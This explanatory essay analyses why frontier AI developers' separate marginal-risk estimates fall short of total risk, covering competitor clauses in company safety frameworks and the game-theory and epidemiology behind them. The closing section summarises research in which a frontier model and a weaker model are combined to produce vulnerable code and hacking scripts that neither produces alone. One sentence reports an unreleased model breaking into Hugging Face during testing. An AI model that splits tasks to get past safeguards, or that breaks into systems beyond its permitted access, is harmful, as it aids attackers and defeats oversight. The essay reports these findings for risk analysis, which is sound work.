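# Why the marginal risks of several frontier AI developers do not add up to the total risk

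## Marginal risk and the policies that measure it against competitors

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. Since 2023, many of them have published safety frameworks that describe how they test new models for dangerous abilities and what protections they will put in place. The worst dangers, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI model helped to make, have no track record that could be used to estimate their probability. Developers therefore often estimate only how much a model adds to the danger that would exist without it, which is called the model's marginal risk.

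Suppose two developers each offer a model that could help a small group carry out the same attack, and the chance of the attack in the coming year is 9 in 1,000 (an invented figure). If only one developer withdrew its model, the attackers would use the other, and the chance would still be very nearly 9 in 1,000. Each developer can therefore truthfully report that it adds almost no risk, and the two reported risks would add up to far less than 9 in 1,000. But if both developers withdrew their models, nearly all of the risk would disappear.

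Total risk is the probability of catastrophe with all developers operating as they do, which in the example is 9 in 1,000. Absolute risk is the risk that one developer's own models pose, with no deduction for what other developers' models would do anyway. Either model would be enough for the attack, so each developer's absolute risk is also about 9 in 1,000. Marginal risk is the risk with a model or developer minus the risk in a stated baseline, which is the situation used for comparison. Each developer in the example used the current world without itself as the baseline. This gives a but-for estimate, which is total risk minus the risk that would remain if that developer dropped out and all others stayed as they are.

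Published documents use these words more loosely. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, defines absolute risk as the total amount of risk, without specifying whose. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "absolute" both for the risk left over after Anthropic's own safeguards and for the level of risk that AI systems impose industry-wide. The two senses would coincide if there were only one developer, but with several, a reader has to check each time which one the writer means.

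### What a model is compared with

Other industries routinely estimate marginal risk. In European transport regulation, a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues consider the marginal approach generally sensible, partly because a comparison can be meaningful even when nobody can quantify the absolute probability. The result depends heavily on the baseline, as the two-developer example shows.

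| Baseline | What each developer in the example would report |
|---|---|
| No access to any AI model | About 9 in 1,000 |
| Tools or models of a fixed past date | About 9 in 1,000, if nothing available at that date could have supported the attack |
| The developer's own previous model | About 9 in 1,000 for its first model able to support the attack, close to zero for the successors |
| A competitor's current model | Close to zero |

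The frameworks often use a baseline from a fixed date. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model meets the "High" threshold for biological and chemical danger if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. Anthropic likewise defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release in 2026 doesn't change what was available in 2021, so two developers who both use that baseline cannot lower each other's measured marginal risk.

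A developer's own previous model is a baseline that moves with each release. The UK's AI Security Institute used this baseline in 2024 when it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier version, and Anthropic uses something similar to decide when a new model needs a new risk analysis between its regular reports. With this baseline, many small increases in risk could add up to a large one, but they would all come from the same developer's models.

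Only the competitor baseline has developers measure their risk against each other, so that each treats the other's model as part of the world as given. Williams and colleagues find this use of marginal risk unusual. They remark that an aviation company would struggle to persuade a regulator that it may relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. The nearest parallel they offer is biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many already hold may count as a small addition to the risk. However, those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, and frontier AI developers mostly do not.

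### The competitor clauses, 2023 to 2025

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) refer, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Some of the six reserve a right to weaken their safeguards when a competitor's are weak, while others only compare a model with whatever else is available to people.

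Anthropic was the first developer whose policy took competitors into account, though at first only narrowly. In the original *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, it said that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with government authorities. Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help to prevent it. Version 2.0, of October 2024, broadened this clause considerably, and the broader clause remained in version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025.

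That clause applies when another developer passes one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation that reduces the risk to acceptable levels. This reasoning is a qualitative but-for estimate, which takes the other developer's poorly protected model as given and counts only the risk that Anthropic's model adds.

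A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made the policy's limit on risk conditional on what other developers did. The policy itself opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels", from which a reader would expect a limit on absolute risk.

OpenAI had no such provision in its first *Preparedness Framework*, of December 2023. It added one, under the heading "Marginal risk", in version 2, dated 15 April 2025. The trigger is that another developer has released, or developed, a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in one of the areas that OpenAI tracks, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a system could raise the baseline risk of severe harm in the world and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. (Severe harm means thousands of deaths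 or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.) It could then adjust its own safeguards in that area, but it accepts more conditions than Anthropic did:

- It must first "rigorously confirm" that the scenario has occurred.
- It must assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

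OpenAI wrote more briefly in its announcement of the new version that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line.

In practice, the condition about overall risk tests only the change that OpenAI's own adjustment would make, assuming the competitor's conduct stays the same, so it does not limit total risk. Suppose the first of the two developers drops its safeguards. The second confirms this and follows, which barely changes the total. Restoring the first developer's safeguards would then also barely change the total, so the test gives that developer no reason to restore them. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer does set a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but that minimum depends on the competitor's safeguards.

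The framework does not make clear how OpenAI would carry out the rigorous confirmation. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do it well. Competitors keep many protections confidential, and what they publish about their models' abilities may be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. Even judging one's own model is difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter "ASL-3" protections, it said it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

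A competitor's model can also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions, even when the marginal-risk clause is not used. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether the safeguards for a proposed release are sufficient. The factors listed in Version 2 for this judgement include the model's capability, the threat it poses, its safeguards and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To establish that baseline, the group reviews other developers' models that have crossed the thresholds, together with public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI does not explain how much weight it gives the baseline. Its duty of public acknowledgement applies to adjustments under the marginal-risk clause, so a high baseline might influence an ordinary judgement of sufficiency without anyone outside the company learning of it.

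Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, moved in the other direction during 2025. Its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, of May 2024, did not refer to marginal risk relative to competitors. In the second, of February 2025, it wrote that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones, a condition that could have applied to almost everything in the document. It removed that condition in version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025. The remaining comparisons mainly concerned security, the protection of a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) against theft. Google DeepMind may adjust the security level it recommends if a model's capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security, since the marginal benefit of higher security is then limited. This applies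 the logic of marginal risk to a safeguard instead of a model, because a thief who cannot get one model can take an equivalent one elsewhere. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to permit comparison with openly available models for security, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code permits the same for safety measures.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, of February 2025, went furthest in making the comparison part of the definition of danger. It set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's potentially catastrophic threat scenarios. According to an appendix, a uniquely enabling model is an essential controlling factor in the outcome, and a model meets the critical threshold if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". In the two-developer example, neither model would meet this but-for test, because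 the attack could go ahead with the other. The first model would have been critical when it was released and stopped being critical when the second arrived, even though the model had not changed and the world was no safer.

Meta's test also applies earlier than the clauses of Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two companies first classify a model as dangerous and then ask whether a competitor's conduct allows weaker protection. Under Meta's definition, a competitor's model could keep Meta's own model from being classed as critical at all. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the definition in practice. "This particular model" could conceivably be read leniently to mean models of its kind, though the wording does not suggest that.

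Microsoft and Amazon also published their first frameworks in February 2025, but the case for counting them among the six is weaker because neither names a competitor. Microsoft considers the "marginal capability uplift" that a model gives over currently available tools and information, including open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Even so, a baseline of whatever is available now includes competitors' models as they are released, at least the open ones, so it can become a competitor baseline without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI avoids this by insisting on the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

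These statements describe what a company may do or will consider. They do not show that any company has lowered a safeguard on such grounds.

### The revisions of 2026

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, chiefly under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code of practice. It has no clause for adjusting safeguards to those of a competitor. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model without further measures if the risk left after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI kept the earlier competitor clause, however, which is in its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*. In announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

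On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its voluntary framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company had concluded that its coming model Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Neither event involved competitors' safeguards. On 1 September OpenAI was still judging Astra by the framework's thresholds in its post *Path to Astra*, which linked to the April 2025 update that introduced the clause on competitors.

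Anthropic made a deeper change with version 3.0 of its policy, effective 24 February 2026, which Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite. Four revisions followed, on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July, the last of them version 3.4. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible course depends on what the others do. It argues that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers, and that what matters for society is the risk to the "ecosystem as a whole". If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued with weak ones, Anthropic argues, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

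Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever other companies do, such as maintaining at least its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It describes its earlier policy as a promise to bring its models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description is generous given the policy's 2025 footnote, which Williams and Freund call an "escape clause" in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary. They point out that the footnote made all of the old commitments conditional in principle.

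The starting point did change, on their reading. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with a high level of safeguards and could lower it if competitors did not match it. Under the new one, it begins lower and goes up if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. An appendix sets out the conditions for going up. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. This second commitment does not apply if even one such competitor has weak safeguards or if the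 evidence about one is thin. Anthropic also promises a significant effort, though not necessarily a delay, to match any single competitor's markedly better safeguard that it could adopt at comparable cost. It says that it may also pause in cases the appendix does not cover.

Marginal risk now has a formal place in Anthropic's *Risk Reports*, which the company has committed to publishing every three to six months. Anthropic defines a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic assumes that other developers' behavior is fixed when it calls those risks unavoidable, and those developers could assume the same about Anthropic.

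For each threat, the policy also requires Anthropic to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when it regards a model as posing significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited. If it finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal analysis, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation. Under this policy, the two developers in the example would have to publish the 9 in 1,000 alongside the marginal figure close to zero. The 2025 footnote called only for a general acknowledgement of the overall risk.

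Marginal analysis can also change who must approve a *Risk Report*. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. When marginal analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. Williams and Freund describe a rule of this kind as already part of version 3.0. The rule is a real check, though Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the role was major. The company must obtain an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted, or when the trust asks for one, but relying on marginal analysis does not by itself trigger this requirement.

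Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, but came to prefer it to keeping the old promise and later invoking the escape clause. The clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal increase in risk was small even when it was not. That incentive remains under the new rules, since a small marginal figure still helps the case for going ahead, but the company has to make the argument in public and beside an estimate of its absolute risk. Anthropic could correctly state in a *Risk Report* that the industry-wide risk is high and that Anthropic adds little to it. It does not commit to saying how that risk divides among the developers who create it.

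## Why the separate estimates add up to less than the total

Whether the developers' separate figures add up to the industry-wide risk depends on how their risks overlap. If two models are interchangeable, their risks overlap completely, and both figures are close to zero. Adding a third developer, whose model is dangerous in a different way, makes the example more realistic.

In this example, the first two developers are A and B, and the chance of the biological attack is still 9 in 1,000. A third developer, C, has a model that is of no use to those attackers but has a 3 in 1,000 chance of leading to another kind of catastrophe. For simplicity, we assume that the two catastrophes cannot both happen in the same year, so their chances add up to a total risk of 12 in 1,000 with all three developers operating. These figures are again invented.

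To work out how much risk one developer adds, we need to know the risk both in the actual world and in worlds where some developers are missing. The risk function, v(S), gives the risk if only the developers in the set S operated. With three developers, there are eight such sets, including the empty set.

| Developers operating | Risk, in chances per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A only | 9 |
| B only | 9 |
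| C only | 3 |
| A and B | 9 |
| A and C | 12 |
| B and C | 12 |
| A, B and C | 12 |

The function leaves out any risk that would exist without frontier developers, so its value for the empty set is zero.

A's but-for estimate is the total risk minus the risk without A, or v(ABC) − v(BC) = 12 − 12 = 0. B's is v(ABC) − v(AC) = 12 − 12 = 0, and C's is v(ABC) − v(AB) = 12 − 9 = 3. The three estimates sum to 3, so they leave out three quarters of the total risk. C's standalone risk is a third of A's or B's, yet C is the only one that appears to add any risk.

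Each estimate correctly measures the effect of halting one developer while the other two continue. If a regulator could halt only one, C would be the right choice, because halting A or B alone would not reduce the risk. But the estimates are not shares of the total, and they can't be used to predict what would happen if several developers stopped. Halting A and B together would cut the risk from 12 to 3, even though their separate estimates are both zero.

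### The general rule and its proof

Functions like v(S) come from cooperative game theory, where they usually represent the profit a group of players could earn by working together. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) treats the possible groups as the corners of a cube, or of a higher-dimensional cube if there are more than three players. Each edge joins two groups that differ by one player and is labeled with the amount that player adds by joining. In the three-developer example, A has four edges, two labeled 9 for the groups without B and two labeled 0 for the groups with B. All four of C's edges are labeled 3. The but-for estimates use only three of the twelve edges, the ones that meet at the corner where all three developers are present.

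A risk function is submodular if a developer never adds more risk when more developers are already present. In symbols, if S is part of a larger set T and developer i is in neither, then v(S with i) − v(S) is at least as large as v(T with i) − v(T). The example meets this condition on every edge. For any submodular risk function that is zero for the empty set, the but-for estimates sum to at most the total.

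The proof adds the developers one at a time. The risk starts at zero and ends at the total, so the steps in between must sum to the total:

v(ABC) = [v(A) − 0] + [v(AB) − v(A)] + [v(ABC) − v(AB)]

Each bracket is the risk one developer adds when only those who arrived before it are present. The developer's but-for estimate is the risk it adds when all the others are present, which is the same group or a larger one. By submodularity, no developer's but-for estimate can exceed its bracket, so the estimates cannot add up to more than the total. In the example, the brackets are 9, 0 and 3, and the but-for estimates are 0, 0 and 3.

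The two sums are equal if the risks are additive, meaning that each developer adds the same amount of risk whoever else is present. That amount is the developer's standalone risk, as it is for C. If the risk function is submodular, the sums are equal only when the risks are additive. The proof works for every order of arrival, so if the sums are equal, each developer must add the same amount at every point in every order.

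*Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (Augustine, Chen and colleagues, 2010) applies the same inequality to wages. In its model, a firm pays each employee what it would lose if that employee left. If the profit function is submodular (the paper says "convex", which most game theorists use for the opposite property), total wages never exceed the profit and may fall well short of it, and the owners keep the difference. With risk in place of profit, the difference is risk that no developer reports. A lemma in the same paper implies that standalone risks sum to at least the total. In the example, they sum to 9 + 9 + 3 = 21.

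If every possible catastrophe needs only one developer's model, the shortfall is the probability that two or more developers would each be enough to cause a catastrophe in the coming year. When only one developer would be enough, removing that developer prevents the catastrophe, so its but-for estimate includes this possibility. When two or more would be enough, the catastrophe still happens if any one of them is removed, so no developer's estimate includes it. The but-for estimates therefore add up to the probability that exactly one developer would be enough. Philosophers call having more causes than the outcome needs overdetermination, and in the example it accounts for the missing 9 in 1,000.

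### Order of entry

Each bracket in the proof is an order-of-entry increment, the risk that a developer adds to that of the developers already present when it arrives. If A arrives first, B second and C third, the increments are 9 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C. If B arrives before A, B's increment is 9 and A's is 0. The increments sum to 12 in all six orders, and would do so even if the function were not submodular, because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once.

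Augustine and colleagues compare a payment scheme of this kind to seniority in a unionised industry. An employee's pay reflects what they contributed when they joined. It cannot fall when others join later, and it stays the same or rises when someone more senior leaves. Similarly, A's increment is still 9 after B arrives, whereas A's but-for estimate drops from 9 to 0 even though A's model has not changed. If A later closed down, B's increment would rise from 0 to 9. The split between A and B therefore depends entirely on who came first. The Shapley value removes this arbitrary dependence by averaging over all orders of arrival.

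Epidemiologists do the same calculation in reverse, by removing causes. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) remove risk factors for a disease from a hypothetical population one at a time and record the fraction of all cases that each removal prevents. These fractions sum to the effect of removing all the factors together, whatever the order. The ordinary attributable fraction, which is the epidemiologist's but-for estimate, is the fraction for a factor removed first, while all the others are still in place.

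Ferguson and colleagues used data from INTERSTROKE, a study of stroke patients and matched controls in 32 countries, to examine ten risk factors, including high blood pressure, physical inactivity and smoking. They estimated that a population that had never had any of the ten would have 88.6% fewer ischaemic strokes (those caused by a blocked vessel). The ten factors can be removed in more than 3.6 million different orders, and each order divides the same 88.6% among them differently. The researchers sampled 10,000 of these orders. A factor removed late may prevent fewer strokes because earlier removals have already prevented some of them. For example, treating high blood pressure prevents fewer strokes if everyone already eats well. The estimates depend on a diagram of what causes what, which the researchers had to assume and which they describe as at best a rough approximation.

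### Two ways for small figures to mislead

Small estimates of marginal risk can mislead for two reasons. The first is that several developers may make their estimates at the same time, each assuming that the others are present. Part of the risk is then missing from all the estimates, so their sum is too low. Estimates of 0, 0 and 3, for example, add up to 3 even though the total risk is higher.

In the second case, each developer compares a new release with what was available just before it. These figures do add up to the total risk, but each may be small enough to pass without objection. If a rule permits any release that adds less than 0.5 in 1,000, and every release adds 0.2 in 1,000, the total risk reaches 12 in 1,000 after sixty releases without anyone breaking the rule. The remedy in this case is to keep a running total and set a limit on it.

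Williams and colleagues call this second pattern a "boiling frog" effect, and note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* attributes it to baselines that include the most dangerous models already available. Against such a baseline, each model may seem to add an acceptable amount of risk while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The paper finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that they state it clearly and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes too high.

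In a blog post, *marginal risk is bs*, the AI researcher David Scott Krueger also argues that a developer can make each increase in risk smaller without slowing down, by taking smaller steps more often. He adds that the total grows faster when there are more developers. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the month's increase is about 10%. One could in principle limit how fast a developer may add risk, but Krueger had not seen anyone propose it.

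A competitor baseline can lead to either problem, depending on when the developer applies it. If A, B and C each measure their model once, at release, against the competitors' models available then, they publish 9, 0 and 3. If A repeats the comparison after B's release, A's figure becomes 0, and a reader who adds up the latest figure from every developer again gets 3. The 2025 competitor clauses of Anthropic and OpenAI can prompt this repeated comparison, since a rival's later release can trigger them.

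Even estimates made on the day of release add up to the total only if each developer counts all the models released before its own and no others. Suppose A and B are both a week from release. If each counts the other's model as already present, as Anthropic's 2025 clause could allow, both report 0, and neither report includes the risk of 9 in 1,000. If each compares its model with the world as it is that week, both report 9 in 1,000, and the sum is too high.

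### How large the shortfall is

Three simple models show what makes the missing part large. All of them have N equally dangerous developers.

In the first model, each of N developers independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Removing one developer prevents a catastrophe only if that developer would have caused one and none of the other N − 1 would have, so each adds p(1 − p)^(N−1) to the total. With five developers and p = 1%, the total is 4.90%, each developer adds 0.96%, and the five estimates sum to 4.80%, or 98% of the total. With p = 50%, the total is 96.9%, but each developer adds only 3.1%, and the sum is 16% of the total, because more than one developer would usually cause a catastrophe and removing any one of them would not prevent it.

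When the risks are small, the separate estimates add up to less than the total by a fraction roughly equal to half the combined risk of the other developers. For five developers at 1% each, this is half of 4%, or 2%, which matches the exact figure. For a given total risk, the number of developers hardly matters. Fifty developers at 0.1% each create almost the same total as five at 1%, and their estimates sum to just under 98% of it. If the total is 5%, the sum never falls below 97% of it for any number of equal, independent developers.

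In the second model, all the developers train their models by similar methods, and there is a probability q that these methods have a defect that would cause a catastrophe even if only one developer used them. The total risk is then q whether there is one developer or fifty. If there are at least two, each one's marginal risk is zero, and so is the sum of the estimates, whatever the value of q.

In the third model, developers have both a shared flaw and independent risks. With five developers, a shared risk q of 4% and an independent risk p of 0.2% each, the total is 1 − 0.96 × 0.998^5, or 4.96%. Each developer adds 0.96 × 0.002 × 0.998^4, or 0.19%, and the five estimates sum to 0.95%.

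| Model, with five developers | Total risk | Each adds | Sum of estimates | Sum as part of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, p = 1% | 4.90% | 0.96% | 4.80% | 98% |
| Independent, p = 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% | 15.6% | 16% |
| Shared flaw, q = 4% | 4.00% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Both, q = 4% and p = 0.2% | 4.96% | 0.19% | 0.95% | 19% |

The first and last rows have the same number of developers and nearly the same total risk, yet the estimates add up to 98% of that total in one row and 19% in the other. Having many developers doesn't cause a large shortfall unless the risk at each one is very high or they share a risk.

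A reader who sees only the but-for estimates cannot tell which case applies, since a figure of 0.19% might come from a developer in a fairly safe industry or from one in the last row. Comparing the estimate with the developer's absolute risk helps distinguish the two. In the first row, the absolute risk is 1.00% and the marginal risk is 0.96%, so there is little overlap. In the last row, they are 4.19% and 0.19%, so other developers would also create most of this developer's risk. Anthropic's current rules for its *Risk Reports* would in principle let a reader make this comparison.

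### A dispute about the arithmetic

Krueger's post originally contained a simpler estimate. There are between three and ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, so "naively" one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Krueger doubted that a reduction of this size could make an unacceptable chance of human extinction acceptable. The calculation treats the risks as equal and additive. It is nearly exact for five independent developers that each pose a 1% risk, because each adds about a fifth of the total.

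A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI risk, answered with a counterexample. In it, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI that could kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and has a 10% chance of having aligned its system well enough to prevent disaster. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and nine tenths of this gives an 89.28% chance of disaster. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 86.4%. Removing any one of the three therefore lowers the risk by 2.88 percentage points, or 1/31 of the total, and their but-for estimates sum to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total.

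The commenter also noticed that most of the remaining risk came with the first developer. One developer alone would create a risk of 72%, the second would add 14.4 percentage points and the third 2.88, so the increments, counted in order of entry, do sum to 89.28%.

Krueger agreed that the analysis had been too naive and corrected the post with a footnote giving two reasons why the simple division overstates marginal risk. The first is overdetermination, which Krueger compares to drawing two aces when one is enough to win. The second is that the developers use similar technology, so their risks are correlated, more like coins that all land heads if the first one does than like separate coin tosses. Krueger told the commenter that this correlation was the main problem he had in mind, and that the simple division is more accurate when the risk is small.

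The three models support Krueger on both points and suggest that correlation matters more. They also show that the gap can be large even when catastrophe is unlikely. In the model with both kinds of risk, the total is under 5%, and each developer adds only 1/26 of it. The commenter needed an 80% chance of catastrophe at each developer to get such a large gap, and someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely could reject that premise and keep the naive figure.

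The correction weakens Krueger's arithmetic but strengthens his case for distrusting marginal figures. If one developer's marginal risk were always between a third and a tenth of the total, a reader could estimate the total by multiplying. When developers share a flaw, there is no such limit, and the total risk can be large even if every marginal figure is zero. The post's moral objections to marginal risk do not depend on the size of this factor. The footnote also mentions an opposite effect, in which more developers means more competition, which might lead all of them to take greater risks. A but-for estimate omits this effect if it holds the other developers' conduct fixed.

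### When the estimates add up to more than the total

All of these shortfalls depend on the risk function being submodular, which is an empirical assumption that may be false. Suppose an attack needs the models of two developers, D and E, because each model can do something the other cannot. The risk is zero with either model alone and 9 in 1,000 with both. Removing either developer would prevent the attack, so each has a but-for estimate of 9 in 1,000, and the two estimates sum to 18 in 1,000. In general, if each developer adds more risk when more developers are already present, the inequality in the proof reverses and the estimates sum to at least the total.

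The reverse case, in which separate estimates add up to more than the total, is familiar in epidemiology. The population attributable fraction of a risk factor is the probability of disease in the whole population minus the probability among people without the factor, divided by the probability in the whole population. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that the fractions for different factors, taken one at a time, will usually sum to more than 100%, although people often read each fraction as the share of the disease that the factor causes. In the model of causation behind much of epidemiology, a case of disease occurs when a sufficient set of conditions is complete, and removing any one of them prevents it. A heart attack that needed both high blood pressure and high cholesterol therefore counts in full towards each factor's fraction.

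Separate estimates can add up to more or less than the total, even when the patients' measurements are the same. In a hypothetical population with 100 heart attacks, high blood pressure alone caused 30 and high cholesterol alone caused another 30. The other 40 patients had both. If those 40 heart attacks needed both factors, removing either factor would prevent 70 heart attacks, and the fractions attributed to the two factors would add up to 140%. If either factor was enough, removing one would prevent only 30, and the fractions would add up to 60%.

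If the 40 were split evenly between the two types, each fraction would be 50% and the sum would be 100%, even though the two factors would still be far from additive. So when it is unclear whether a risk function is submodular, a sum that matches the total doesn't prove that the separate figures are the right shares. Developers' risks could mix in the same way, with some catastrophes that any one model could cause and others that need several.

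*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* avoids the problem by attributing cases to types of sufficient set instead of to single factors. Epidemiologists draw each set as a pie whose slices are the conditions that must occur together to cause the disease. The paper calculates a weight for each class of pie, and the weights sum to exactly 100%. Doing the same for the three developers would attribute 9 in 1,000 to "A or B" and 3 in 1,000 to C. This would account for the total risk but would not show how much of the 9 in 1,000 is due to A.

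Attributable fractions can also be too low for each factor, even when they sum to more than 100%. In 1988, Sander Greenland and James Robins distinguished between excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, and etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a causal part. The usual formulas estimate excess cases, and according to Levine they usually greatly understate the number of etiologic cases. *Causal models in epidemiology* illustrates the difference with workers who breathe in an allergen. Some who develop asthma might have developed it later anyway. The allergen brought their illness forward, but a comparison of how many workers had asthma by the end of the study would not count them as excess cases. Similarly, if one AI developer's model causes a catastrophe in March that a competitor's model would otherwise have caused in October, a but-for estimate for the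 whole year would put the first developer's contribution at zero.

Levine agrees with the statistician Oscar Kempthorne that it is meaningless to divide causation numerically among forces that act together. She accepts that an attributable fraction can still be used to answer the narrower question of how much disease would disappear if the excess risk did, but only if someone can describe an intervention that would remove that risk and change nothing else. Her example is obesity. Diet and exercise, liposuction and gene therapy would all reduce the number of obese people but would have different effects on how many die. The intervention must also be specified for the risk function. The value of v(BC), the risk without A, may depend on whether A closed and its staff and customers went to B and C, or A stopped under an agreement that also bound the other two.

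## Whether other developers can be treated as a fixed background

In the three-developer example, A's but-for estimate is zero because the example assumes that B's model would do all the harm A's would otherwise have done, and that B would carry on as before if A left. For real developers, whether the first assumption holds depends on how people would use the remaining models, and whether the second holds depends on how competitors react to one another.

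### Whether attackers would use another model

Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which a developer could lower its safeguards to the level of an equally capable competitor without changing the risk of misuse. Attackers must know about the competitor's poorly protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

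Attackers might not know which model is the most dangerous, because its abilities may not be public, and might use a better-known one instead. Switching is probably easy usually, but moving from a company's hosted service to an open model can take computing power and technical work. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements of attackers' behaviour. A group that plans an attack for months will probably find the weakest model, so the first two conditions may come closest to holding for the worst attacks.

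Much of the shortfall remains even if some attackers would not switch. Suppose half of the attackers in the example would start with A's model and half with B's, and four in five would switch if their first choice disappeared. Withdrawing A's model would then reduce the risk by a fifth of half of 9 in 1,000, or 0.9 in 1,000, and withdrawing B's would do the same. With C's 3, the three estimates sum to 4.8 in 1,000, well short of the total of 12. The sum would reach 12 only if nobody switched.

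### Combinations of models

The third condition fails if two models can do together what neither can do alone. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this on the models of the time. Many malicious tasks combine a hard but innocent part with an easy but malicious one. An attacker can complete such a task without defeating either model's safeguards, by giving the hard part to a frontier model that refuses harmful requests and the malicious part to a weaker model that refuses very little.

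In one experiment, researchers tried to get models to produce working code with a deliberate security hole, using 100 programming problems with three possible vulnerabilities each. A frontier model wrote a solution without being told about the vulnerability, and a weaker open model then edited the hole into it. GPT-4 judged whether the code both did its job and contained the hole. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of cases. Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama alone succeeded in 2%. Llama's rate rose only to 3% when it carried out both steps itself, so the gain came from combining the models and not just from splitting up the task.

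Two other experiments found similar but smaller gains. An older image model produced explicit pictures of people in unrealistic settings 30% of the time when it edited images from DALL-E 3, while neither model alone exceeded 2%. For hacking scripts, the weaker model generated three harmless tasks related to the real one, the frontier model solved them, and the weaker model used the solutions as worked examples. The best pair succeeded in 22% of cases, compared with 11% for the best single model.

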